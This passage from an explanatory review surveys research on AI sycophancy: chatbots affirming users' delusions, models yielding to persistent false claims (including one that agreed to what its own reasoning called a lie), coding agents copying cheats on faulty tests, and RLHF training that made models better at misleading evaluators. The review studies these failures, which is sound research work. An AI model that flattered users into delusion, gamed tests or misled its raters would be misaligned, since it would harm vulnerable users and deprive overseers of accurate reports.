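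Brooks then described the scenario to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which rated the chance that it was true as "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He confronted ChatGPT again, and after a long exchange it told him that the discovery was not real. He had had access to Gemini through his employer all along, so he could have checked with it on the first day instead of after three weeks.

Gemini was useful to Brooks because he presented the claim in a first message, without weeks of earlier agreement, not because another company made it. The reporters gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts from his conversation with ChatGPT and asked for the next reply. Whichever part of the conversation they were given, both models went along with the delusion much as ChatGPT had. A new chat with ChatGPT might still have been influenced by the earlier agreement, since a memory feature lets it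 draw on a user's previous chats.

More recent experiments support this explanation. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) used simulated users to test several models, including Claude Haiku 5.5. The models correctly criticised delusional claims presented in isolation, but affirmed the same claims in conversation. An instruction to be honest produced open disagreement, but this faded within a few turns once the simulated user resumed the story. The samples were small, and most of the tests used one model. Luthra's explanation is that the models continue the pattern of their own earlier replies, but this is still untested.

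Brooks's case doesn't isolate the effect of sycophancy. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the transcript saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, and pointed to his cannabis use. But Brooks's therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional.

A prediction with a date can also serve as a check. In OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026), a woman named Small went to a Los Angeles bookstore because ChatGPT had said her soulmate would arrive there on 24 May at exactly 3:14 p.m. Nobody came, and she confronted the chatbot. When an earlier meeting had failed to happen, she had accepted the new place and time that ChatGPT supplied.

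### How far the model applies

The model reduces belief to a choice between two statements that the user initially considers equally likely, but people rarely start out thinking an outlandish belief is 50% likely. With the same facts, a user who starts at 1% needs 23 more supporting reports than opposing ones to reach 99%, and would at first state the belief in only one round out of 100. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that a more sceptical starting point lowers the rates, although the differences between conditions remain. The model explains how a suspicion grows better than it explains where the suspicion comes from. It also can't represent a belief whose content changes, as Torres's did.

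Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal user, who reasons perfectly, as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot, since real people reason less well. But this user has no source of information except the chatbot. Real people can ask a friend, read a book or lose interest, and any of these may protect them better than perfect reasoning would.

The main evidence against a general effect is *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each, from a set of 30 that included investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot before making it, while others decided without one. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than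 against it. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82.3% had expected the gap to widen.

A chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic narrowed the gap less, but still didn't widen it compared with no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery, discount it and keep the useful information, as the warned users do in the model. People who used AI less than once a week converged less, which fits this account.

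The experiment is good evidence that ordinary sycophancy doesn't push most people further in the direction they already lean. It is weaker evidence about spirals, because the participants made separate decisions and did not spend weeks developing one idea with a chatbot. An average across 1,500 people could also hide a rare effect.

Nobody knows how rare spirals are. Chandra and colleagues cite almost 300 cases documented by a group called the Human Line Project, and at least 14 deaths that reports had linked to serious cases. Such a count leaves out people who never come forward, and nobody has a matching figure for how many people have conversations of this kind. The common label, *AI psychosis*, is also misleading because it suggests a full psychotic illness. According to *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), most emerging cases centre on delusions, often with grandiose or manic features,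 and typically don't involve hallucinations in the medical sense.

### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Recent models still give in to persistent users. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a second AI model played a mistaken user who never conceded and made a new argument in every turn. Half of the 200 opening questions rested on a false factual assumption and half on a stereotype. The table shows how often each commercial model ended up asserting the false assumption or the stereotype as true.

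| Model | False facts, within 5 turns | False facts, within 25 turns | Stereotypes, within 5 turns | Stereotypes, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false facts include 2 to 8 questions per model where the first answer already lacked the correct position. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, and a human annotator agreed with its verdicts on 88 of 100 sampled turns. Few real users argue this stubbornly, so the percentages don't measure how often models give in during everyday use. They do show that a five-turn test can miss most of the failures that appear by turn 25.

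For models whose written reasoning was accessible, Tang and colleagues found that the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the failures they analysed, so missing knowledge was often not the cause. In one conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed that traffic lights use weight sensors in the road, although its reasoning had described this agreement as a lie.

A single score for sycophancy can hide large differences. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models on short moral dilemmas. After each answer, a simulated user either stated the opposite opinion or merely questioned the answer. How far a model shifted under one kind of pressure barely predicted how far it shifted under the other. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often after a fairly confident opposing opinion than without one, but only 4.7 points more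 often after a mild challenge. Claude Opus 5 did not shift under either. Shifts were also about 40 points larger on dilemmas where a model's own answers had varied from the start, so a user with a difficult question faces more sycophancy than average.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but Huang and Zhang's tests complicate that claim. The mild challenge moved the newer model by 4.0 points, compared with 15.2 for the older one, but the opposing opinion moved the newer model by 25.5 points, compared with 2.9.

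Evidence is also divided on whether sycophancy has increased over time. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no increase. According to a Russian news report, *AI Models No Longer Invent References but Flatter More and More* (Gubailovsky, 2026), a Stanford team repeated tests of 50 known weaknesses on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the weaknesses had practically vanished, but sycophancy was one of three that had grown stronger. Conlon and Schwardmann measured only how far a model's first reply favoured the user's leaning, so the two studies may have measured different behaviour.

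Longer conversations do not make every model worse. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes a test in which researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London simulated a user with symptoms of psychosis. Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while the newer ChatGPT model and Claude tried to slow the user down and became more cautious as the conversation went on.

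## How errors spread through a group that shares a model

A delusional spiral can develop between one user and one chatbot, but when many people use the same AI model, an error can also spread through it from one user to people that user has never met. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced a small bias as it spread this way in a series of experiments with 1,401 participants.

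### From a small bias to a larger one

Glickman and Sharot showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each for half a second, and asked them whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these 5,000 answers and had it classify new sets. Half of these were also sadder, but the program labeled 65.3% of them "more sad", a bias of about 15 percentage points, compared with about 3 for the participants.

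The program could do the task well, reaching 96% accuracy when it learned from correct answers. The problem was the human answers, which were right only 63% of the time. If a program can't predict people's answer to a particular set, its best guess is the more common answer. Two other tests support this explanation. When the program learned from nearly correct answers with a slight tilt towards "more sad", its bias stayed at 3 points. When it learned from random answers with the same tilt, it called every set sad.

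A new group of 50 people then judged 300 sets with the program's help. For each set they gave an answer, saw the program's answer and could change their own. The participants learned the program's bias, so even their first answers, given before they saw the program's, shifted toward "more sad". The share of first answers that were "more sad" rose from 49.9% in earlier trials without the program to 56.3% with it, and reached 61.4% in the last 50 trials.

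Glickman and Sharot repeated the chain with people in the program's place. This middle group saw the first group's answers and then judged sets themselves. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly more than the first group. In two other versions, the researchers misled the final participants about whose answers they were seeing. The table shows how much the final participants' own answers changed. The effect size d is that change divided by the standard deviation, and values above 0.8 usually count as large.

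| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Change in "more sad" answers | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | +6.4 points | 0.84 |
| AI | Another person | +3.9 points | 0.49 |
| People | AI | +2.5 points | 0.29 |
| People | Another person | +0.9 points (not significant) | 0.10 |

The AI's stronger bias and people's greater trust in AI both contributed. Participants changed their answer in 32.7% of disagreements with the AI and 11.3% of disagreements with another person.

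In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what share of a cloud of moving dots was drifting to the right. An algorithm that always gave the correct figure reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points (d = 0.32). One that overestimated by about 25 points raised their average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points (d = 0.28). Both effects were larger in follow-up experiments where each person worked with only one algorithm (d = 0.64 and 0.72). Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although its influence was no greater. People who share a flawed model may therefore not notice how much it influences them.

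The effect also appeared with a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion, which showed white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After viewing some of these pictures, participants picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, however, simulated AI recommendations shifted people's judgements of men and women either towards a stereotype or away from it, depending on the bias the researchers had built in.

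Glickman and Sharot call their result a feedback loop, but they tested only one pass through it, from people to an AI and on to other people. They did not retrain the AI on the last group's answers, so the experiment doesn't show that the bias would keep growing. They also don't establish how long the bias lasts. According to *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, an earlier study by Vicente and Matute found that people kept making a biased AI's mistakes after they stopped working with it.

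### The lock-in model

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) works out mathematically what happens if the loop keeps running. It focuses on lock-in, a state in which a belief has become dominant and contrary evidence no longer dislodges it. In the model, a group of N members, made up of one chatbot and N − 1 users, tries to estimate an unknown number. The users make noisy observations of the number but don't talk to each other. At each step, they combine their own observations with the chatbot's latest estimate, and the chatbot updates its estimate from the users' beliefs.

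The weight of a belief is proportional to the amount of evidence behind it, so ten equally good observations weigh ten times as much as one. The chatbot multiplies the evidence each user reports by λ1, its trust in users, and the users multiply the evidence the chatbot reports by λ2, their trust in the chatbot. A trust of 1 means taking the reported evidence at face value, and a trust of 0 means ignoring it.

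The users' mistake is to treat the chatbot as an independent source, when its estimate already contains their own earlier beliefs. The chatbot makes the same mistake about the users. Each therefore counts old evidence again as if it were new. Qiu and colleagues proved that the group's estimate approaches the true value if (N − 1)λ1λ2 is at most 1, and settles on a false value if

(N − 1)λ1λ2 > 1.

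Suppose 100 users share one chatbot (N = 101), with a trust of 0.12 in each direction. If every user has made one observation, the chatbot counts them as 100 × 0.12 = 12 observations. Each user then adds 0.12 × 12 = 1.44 observations to their own. In the first round this is mostly useful, because nearly all of it comes from other people. But the same observations come back in every later round, multiplied by 1.44 each time. If the users halve their trust to 0.06, the factor falls to 100 × 0.12 × 0.06 = 0.72, and the repeated observations carry less weight each round.

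The following calculation illustrates the difference using the model's rules and invented numbers. Each of the 100 users makes one observation per round trip, and the chatbot makes none. During the first five round trips, all users rely on the same faulty source and overestimate by 10. After that, their observations are correct. The table shows how many observations each user believes they have and how much of the error remains in their estimate.

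| Round trips | Observations counted, factor 1.44 | Observations counted, factor 0.72 | Remaining error, factor 1.44 | Remaining error, factor 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 255 | 27 | 8.9 | 6.1 |
| 20 | 10,879 | 62 | 8.4 | 2.9 |
| 100 | about 5 × 10¹⁶ | 348 | 8.4 | 0.5 |

After 20 round trips the group has made 2,000 observations, but with a factor of 1.44 each user is as confident as if there had been almost 11,000. Most of that weight comes from the first five rounds. The later, correct observations have too little weight to remove the error, which stops shrinking at 8.4. With a factor of 0.72, the early observations gradually count for less and the error fades.

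### Why more observations do not move the threshold

It might seem that users could escape by collecting more evidence of their own. The proof shows why this doesn't work. If every observation has variance σ², the evidence that the members count at time t is

qₜ = (1/σ²) × Σ (t − k) Wᵏ **1**, summed over k from 0 to t.

Here W is a table of who trusts whom and by how much, and **1** is a column of ones. The term with k = 0 is the members' own evidence, which grows in proportion to t. The other terms are evidence that has passed between members k times. The largest eigenvalue of W, √((N − 1)λ1λ2), determines whether these terms shrink or grow with k. The square root appears because a round trip takes two steps. Above the threshold, these terms grow geometrically, so they eventually overtake the linear growth of the members' own evidence.

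Making ten observations per step instead of one has the same effect as dividing σ² by 10. It multiplies both the users' own evidence and the recycled evidence by ten, so the ratio between them stays the same. The threshold doesn't depend on the number of observations.

More observations can still reduce the damage. The theorem establishes that the group will miss the true value, but not by how much. If the early errors in the example were independent instead of shared, they would largely cancel across 100 users, and the final error would typically be about 4% of the error in a single observation. Lock-in is therefore most harmful when the early users make the same mistake, as the people who judged the faces did. More observations from the same faulty source would not correct that mistake.

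The threshold depends on the number of users, so a larger group can lock in at lower levels of trust. With a million users, a trust of just over 0.001 in each direction would be enough. But Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each individual less weight as a group grows. If the chatbot averaged its users' evidence instead of adding it up, λ1 would be 1/(N − 1), and lock-in would require users to trust the chatbot more than themselves.

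Another apparent remedy is to tell AI models to count each source only once. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested this with problems in which two sources supplied three reports each. The instruction brought Claude Haiku 5.5's estimates closer to the correct probability when all three reports from a source were copies, but made them worse when the reports contained independent information. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 of the cases with independent information, and their estimates also moved further from the correct probability because they discarded useful evidence. A model needs information about how its reports are related. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) reports that training a model to recognise relayed evidence reduced amplification in a simulated loop.

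### Simulations and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had GPT-4.1 nano play both 100 people with differing opinions and an authority that summarised the group's opinions and reported back. The four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, came from a Reddit debating forum. Opinions on all four topics converged near one end of the scale in all eight runs.

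The design made this outcome likely. The prompts described the authority as an expert and told the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the issue complex. The simulated people received no new evidence. The topics were also matters of opinion, so the simulation shows how a group can lose diversity but not how it becomes locked into a factual error.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 over about a year. They extracted the concepts in people's messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. Their main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion. The diversity of these concepts fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo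 users, and both trends were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have discovered more uses for the models over time. When the analysis included all concepts, diversity fell for both models.

They then looked at three dates on which the site switched to a newer version of a model. If the newer versions had absorbed users' views and were repeating them, diversity should have begun to fall faster after each switch. On the main measure it did all three times, although other measures gave mixed results for the last GPT-3.5-turbo update. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures showed a decline after updates, but only two of the declines were significant.

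Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A new version might narrow conversations because it answers differently, even if it learned nothing from its users. Diversity is also an indirect measure of error, since people can discuss fewer subjects and still be right about them.

The mathematical model leaves out fact-checking. Qiu and colleagues list it among the forces that could pull a group away from lock-in, and say that how it interacts with the feedback loop is still an open question. In the model's terms, a check could help by keeping some of the recycled evidence out of the loop. If checks halved the evidence that users accept from the chatbot, the factor in the example would fall from 1.44 to 0.72, just as it does when users halve their trust.

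Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for AI influence on people who forecast events on the website Metaculus and found none. Spiro first showed that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro made very similar errors on 568 questions (an average correlation of 0.77). On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than their general movement towards the truth would explain (p = .36).

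This is weak evidence that AI errors don't spread. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it measured. It compared the last forecasts before November 2022 with the first ones after 1 February 2023. At that point ChatGPT was about two months old and none of the three models existed. The forecasters were also more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to follow them.

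Using different models may not make their influence on people's beliefs more varied. *DeliberationBench* (2026) reports that conversations with six models shifted the beliefs of 4,088 Americans on many topics, with no significant overall difference between the models. The shifts resembled those in deliberative polls, where people often change their minds after an informed discussion, so the experiment is not evidence that the models misled people.

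### Cheating among AI agents

A feedback loop can also form between AI agents that read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how cheating spreads among them in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests. An agent could submit correct code, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

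About 80% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and only 7% of those cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, where code that had passed the visible tests was labeled "accepted". After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Even in the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this largely to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

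Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped later agents from cheating. When the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then read it (34%) cheated. Some of them might have cheated without an example, since 30 of 68 lone agents (44%) cheated after reading only the sentence about acceptance. Still, a rejected cheat shows the next agent how to pass the test. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

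Warnings from honest agents worked best before a cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% cheated if it was labelled as accepted in the record. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, one planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

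Handing the work to a fresh agent also reduced the spread of cheating. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate after an accepted cheat was 39%, compared with 32% without one.

The spread also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold for every Claude model or every task. According to Vaid's summary, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

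Vaid's experiments involved no people, so they don't show that a person would copy an error after a reviewer had rejected it. The agents were told not to cheat but could pass the faulty test only by cheating, whereas someone who repeats a rejected factual claim usually gains nothing by it. The results apply more directly to people who approve the work of AI agents. If they rely on the visible tests, they will accept the cheats, and each acceptance makes the next agent more likely to cheat.

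## Checking outputs before they are used for training

Errors also spread through training data. Developers pick up AI-generated text when they collect data from the web, and they also add it on purpose because it costs far less than text written by people. Without a check, training on this text can lead to model collapse, in which a model trained repeatedly on model-generated data loses quality.

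*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates model collapse with a die. Suppose someone rolls a fair die ten times and never gets a 2, which happens about 16% of the time. If they weight a new die to match those rolls, it will never show a 2, and neither will any die modelled on it. A language model can lose rare words and facts in the same way. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites the original finding by Shumailov and colleagues that rare events vanish from the model's output, and later theoretical work in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data stopped a model from improving further. It also notes that researchers have used the term "model collapse" for several different failures. In the experiments below, it means that a model trained on generated data performs worse than the model that generated the data.

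### The breakdown point

A model's output may contain enough good material to train a better model, if something can pick it out. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices, which a conventional program can calculate correctly. The model's first answer was within 1% of the correct one in 20.2% of cases. When it produced 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was that accurate in 60.4% of cases. The candidate the model rated most probable was that accurate in only 19.2% of cases, so the model often failed to pick out a correct answer it had produced.

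Feng and colleagues then worked out how good a verifier has to be. In their theory, a generator labels examples as one of two kinds, and a share p of its labels is wrong. The verifier keeps a correct label with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ, so its catch rate is 1 − ψ. The training set then contains correct and wrong labels in the ratio (1 − p)φ to pψ. The correct ones are in the majority as long as p is below the breakdown point

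p\* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

With unlimited data, a model trained on the remaining labels becomes as accurate as possible if p is below p\*, but always learns the opposite of the right answer if p is above p\*.

Without a check, every label is kept, so φ and ψ are both 1 and the breakdown point p\* is 0.5. A verifier that keeps 90% of the right labels (φ = 0.9) and 30% of the wrong ones (ψ = 0.3) raises p\* to 0.75, so a generator that is wrong 60% of the time becomes usable. Of 100 labels from that generator, 40 are right and 60 are wrong. The verifier keeps 36 of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones, so the new model is trained on twice as many right labels as wrong ones. The breakdown point depends only on the ratio of ψ to φ. A stricter verifier that kept 9% of the right labels and 3% of the wrong ones would have the same breakdown point, but the generator would have to produce ten times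 as many labels to yield the same amount of training data.

The sudden switch from perfect to useless depends on unlimited data and only two possible labels. When Feng and colleagues simulated limited data with one weak verifier, the new model did best with about 10,000 examples and got worse with more.

Feng and colleagues also tested the idea on the eigenvalue task by training new models on up to 10 million of the generator's answers, 50 times as many examples as the generator had learned from. Without a check, the new model was still worse than the generator. With a perfect verifier, which kept only answers within 1% of the truth, accuracy nearly doubled. They also tried verifiers that kept every right answer and a fixed share of the wrong ones. The new model began to outperform the generator at a p\* of about 0.65, equivalent to discarding 46% of the wrong answers.

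The generator was wrong about 80% of the time, so the theory predicts that the verifier would have to discard 75% of the wrong answers, but it needed to discard fewer. A possible reason is that a wrong eigenvalue can be too high or too low, so some of the errors cancel, whereas with two labels every error is in the same direction.

### A stronger model can be a worse verifier

A more capable model seems the obvious substitute for the many tasks where no program can supply the right answer. Feng and colleagues tested this with news summaries. They trained Llama-2 on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with professionally written summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. They used different methods to select some of these summaries, trained new copies of Llama-2 on the selections, and scored the new copies' summaries by how many words they shared with the professional ones.

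Selecting the generated summaries closest to the professional ones worked best. A model trained on the closest eighth outscored one trained on all the professional summaries. When Llama-2 selected the summaries, the resulting model was also better than the one that generated them. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but its selection worked about as well as picking at random.

Llama-3 was good at writing summaries but not at ranking Llama-2's. However, each model only kept the summaries it assigned the highest probability, so the result is weak evidence of how well Llama-3 would do if prompted to look for factual errors. Llama-2 also benefited because most of the articles it summarised were new to it and added information to the training set. Developers should measure φ and ψ on a sample with known answers, since p\* predicted, before any training, which verifiers would work.

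A poorly chosen filter can make model collapse worse. *No Model Required* (2026) cites work in which filtering for linguistically acceptable sentences had this effect. Such a filter may leave sentences that are individually better but remove the unusual ones that a collapsing model is already losing.

### When the same verifier checks every round

A check that helps once may not keep helping. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied what happens when a model generates data, a verifier filters it, and the model retrains on what is left, over and over. In their mathematical model, the verifier has its own estimate of the truth and accepts only examples close enough to it. They proved that the trained model converges to the verifier's estimate. If D₀ is the model's initial distance from that estimate and Dₖ its distance after k rounds,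 then on average

Dₖ² ≤ ρ²ᵏ D₀² + sampling noise,

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. The noise disappears if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster, but to the same place.

This example uses invented numbers and leaves out the noise. The true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 12, and each round moves the model a fifth of the remaining distance to 12.

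| Rounds | Error of a model that starts at 6 | Error of a model that starts at 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Both models improve at first, then pass the true value and take on the verifier's error. The first model ends up better than it started, while the second ends up with twice its original error. A developer who measured progress with the same verifier would see improvement throughout. If the verifier's estimate were correct, both models would converge to the true value.

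Yi and colleagues then tried repeated filtering on images of handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on only 500 real images and retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. A second network rated how real each generated image looked, and only the top 10% for each digit went into the next round. The images became sharper before the improvement levelled off, whereas they deteriorated badly without the filter. After 40 rounds, the best model scored 21.17 on a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images, where lower is better. A generator trained on all 60,000 real images scored 17.56.

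This result depended on more than the generator's 500 training images. The best verifier had learned from all 60,000 images, so its selections gave the generator information missing from those 500. With verifiers trained on fewer images, the generator's performance plateaued earlier or declined. Yi and colleagues attribute the remaining gap partly to the small starting set and partly to the verifier's tendency to reject kinds of images that were harder to generate.

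In a further test, the researchers retrained a small language model on its own news summaries for 15 rounds. When they kept only the summaries closest to human-written ones, the model improved and then levelled off. Without this filter, its score fluctuated around the starting value, so unchecked retraining did not cause collapse in every case. The proof covers only a simple statistical model with a single true answer, and much of language has no such answer.

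### Human approval as a training signal

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the people who rate a model's answers act as the verifier. They can't rate every answer during training, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict their ratings. Yi and colleagues distinguish RLHF from their accept-or-reject filter, but it carries a similar risk because the model learns what raters approve of, including their mistakes.

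One such mistake is the preference for agreement, which Sharma and colleagues found in existing preference data, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training magnifies this preference. In their idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by

e^(β × reward)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The number β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards.

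Suppose that a model agrees with a user's false belief 40% of the time, and that agreeing answers earn 0.5 more reward than correcting ones. The rate of agreement rises to 52% with β = 1 and to 83% with β = 4, although the raters' preference is the same. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time at first, β = 4 would raise the rate to just 7%. This fits Shapira and colleagues' point that the effect nearly disappears when a model is confident of the right answer whatever the user thinks. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising.

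Raters are also less sure of their choices than the data suggest. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. One had preferred an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, that participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

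The experiment shows that asking raters to justify a choice is a poor way to check it. It doesn't show that the original choices were wrong, because the swaps came after them. Wu also reversed some of the labels in a set of preference data to see whether developers would notice. Reversing 10% lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing between a sixth and a third of the labels, depending on the model, halved the strength of the reward signal.

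### Do models learn to mislead their raters?

A model trained on approval might learn to make wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by having people evaluate a model's outputs from before and after such training. In the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long story was right, and could consult the story. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests.

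Approval rose after training, but correctness barely changed. The table shows how the evaluators' performance changed. Its catch rates cover questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Approval | Evaluators' error rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained for the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
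| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing between two answers. The evaluators spent as much time on the later outputs as on the earlier ones, or slightly more, so they had not become careless. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. In programming, it wrote code that was harder to read and often passed all the tests the evaluators thought of. Training had encouraged such code by rewarding the model only for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

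Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on the reading results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the training code had cut the stories to about a tenth of their average length. According to GPT-4o, about 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could not check answers against the text and could reward only how convincing the argument sounded.

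Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with a newer language model and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of accuracy. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy fell back to near chance. The reward still didn't increase at the expense of accuracy, so the missing text was not the only cause of the original pattern.

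Wen and colleagues defended the design as realistic in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that many developers shorten texts to save computing power, and that human raters with little time can't check long documents either. The reply fairly describes hurried raters, but it narrows the finding to training in which the verifier can't see the evidence, whereas the original paper had presented its methods as standard practice.

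The challenge doesn't overturn all of the findings. Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. About 30% of the problem descriptions in the programming experiment were cut short, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of that result. The programming experiment is therefore the stronger evidence that this kind of training can make errors harder to catch.

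*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern when it compared a model before and after RLHF. The share of responses with the top rating rose to more than 80%, but all four kinds of misleading language it measured also became more frequent, including unverified claims and statements that are true but misleading. Training can also reward fabricated references, because, as *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out, an answer that only looks sourced earns the same approval as one that is, unless somebody checks.

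### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model, then withdrew it because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

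OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes makes sycophancy worse. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

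Several checks failed to stop OpenAI from releasing a sycophantic update. The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests of skills and behaviour, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

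The trial measured much the same thing that the new training signal rewarded, so it was not an independent check. If people like flattery, a flattering model will score well on both. The expert testers judged the model by a different standard, and they were the only ones who gave a warning.

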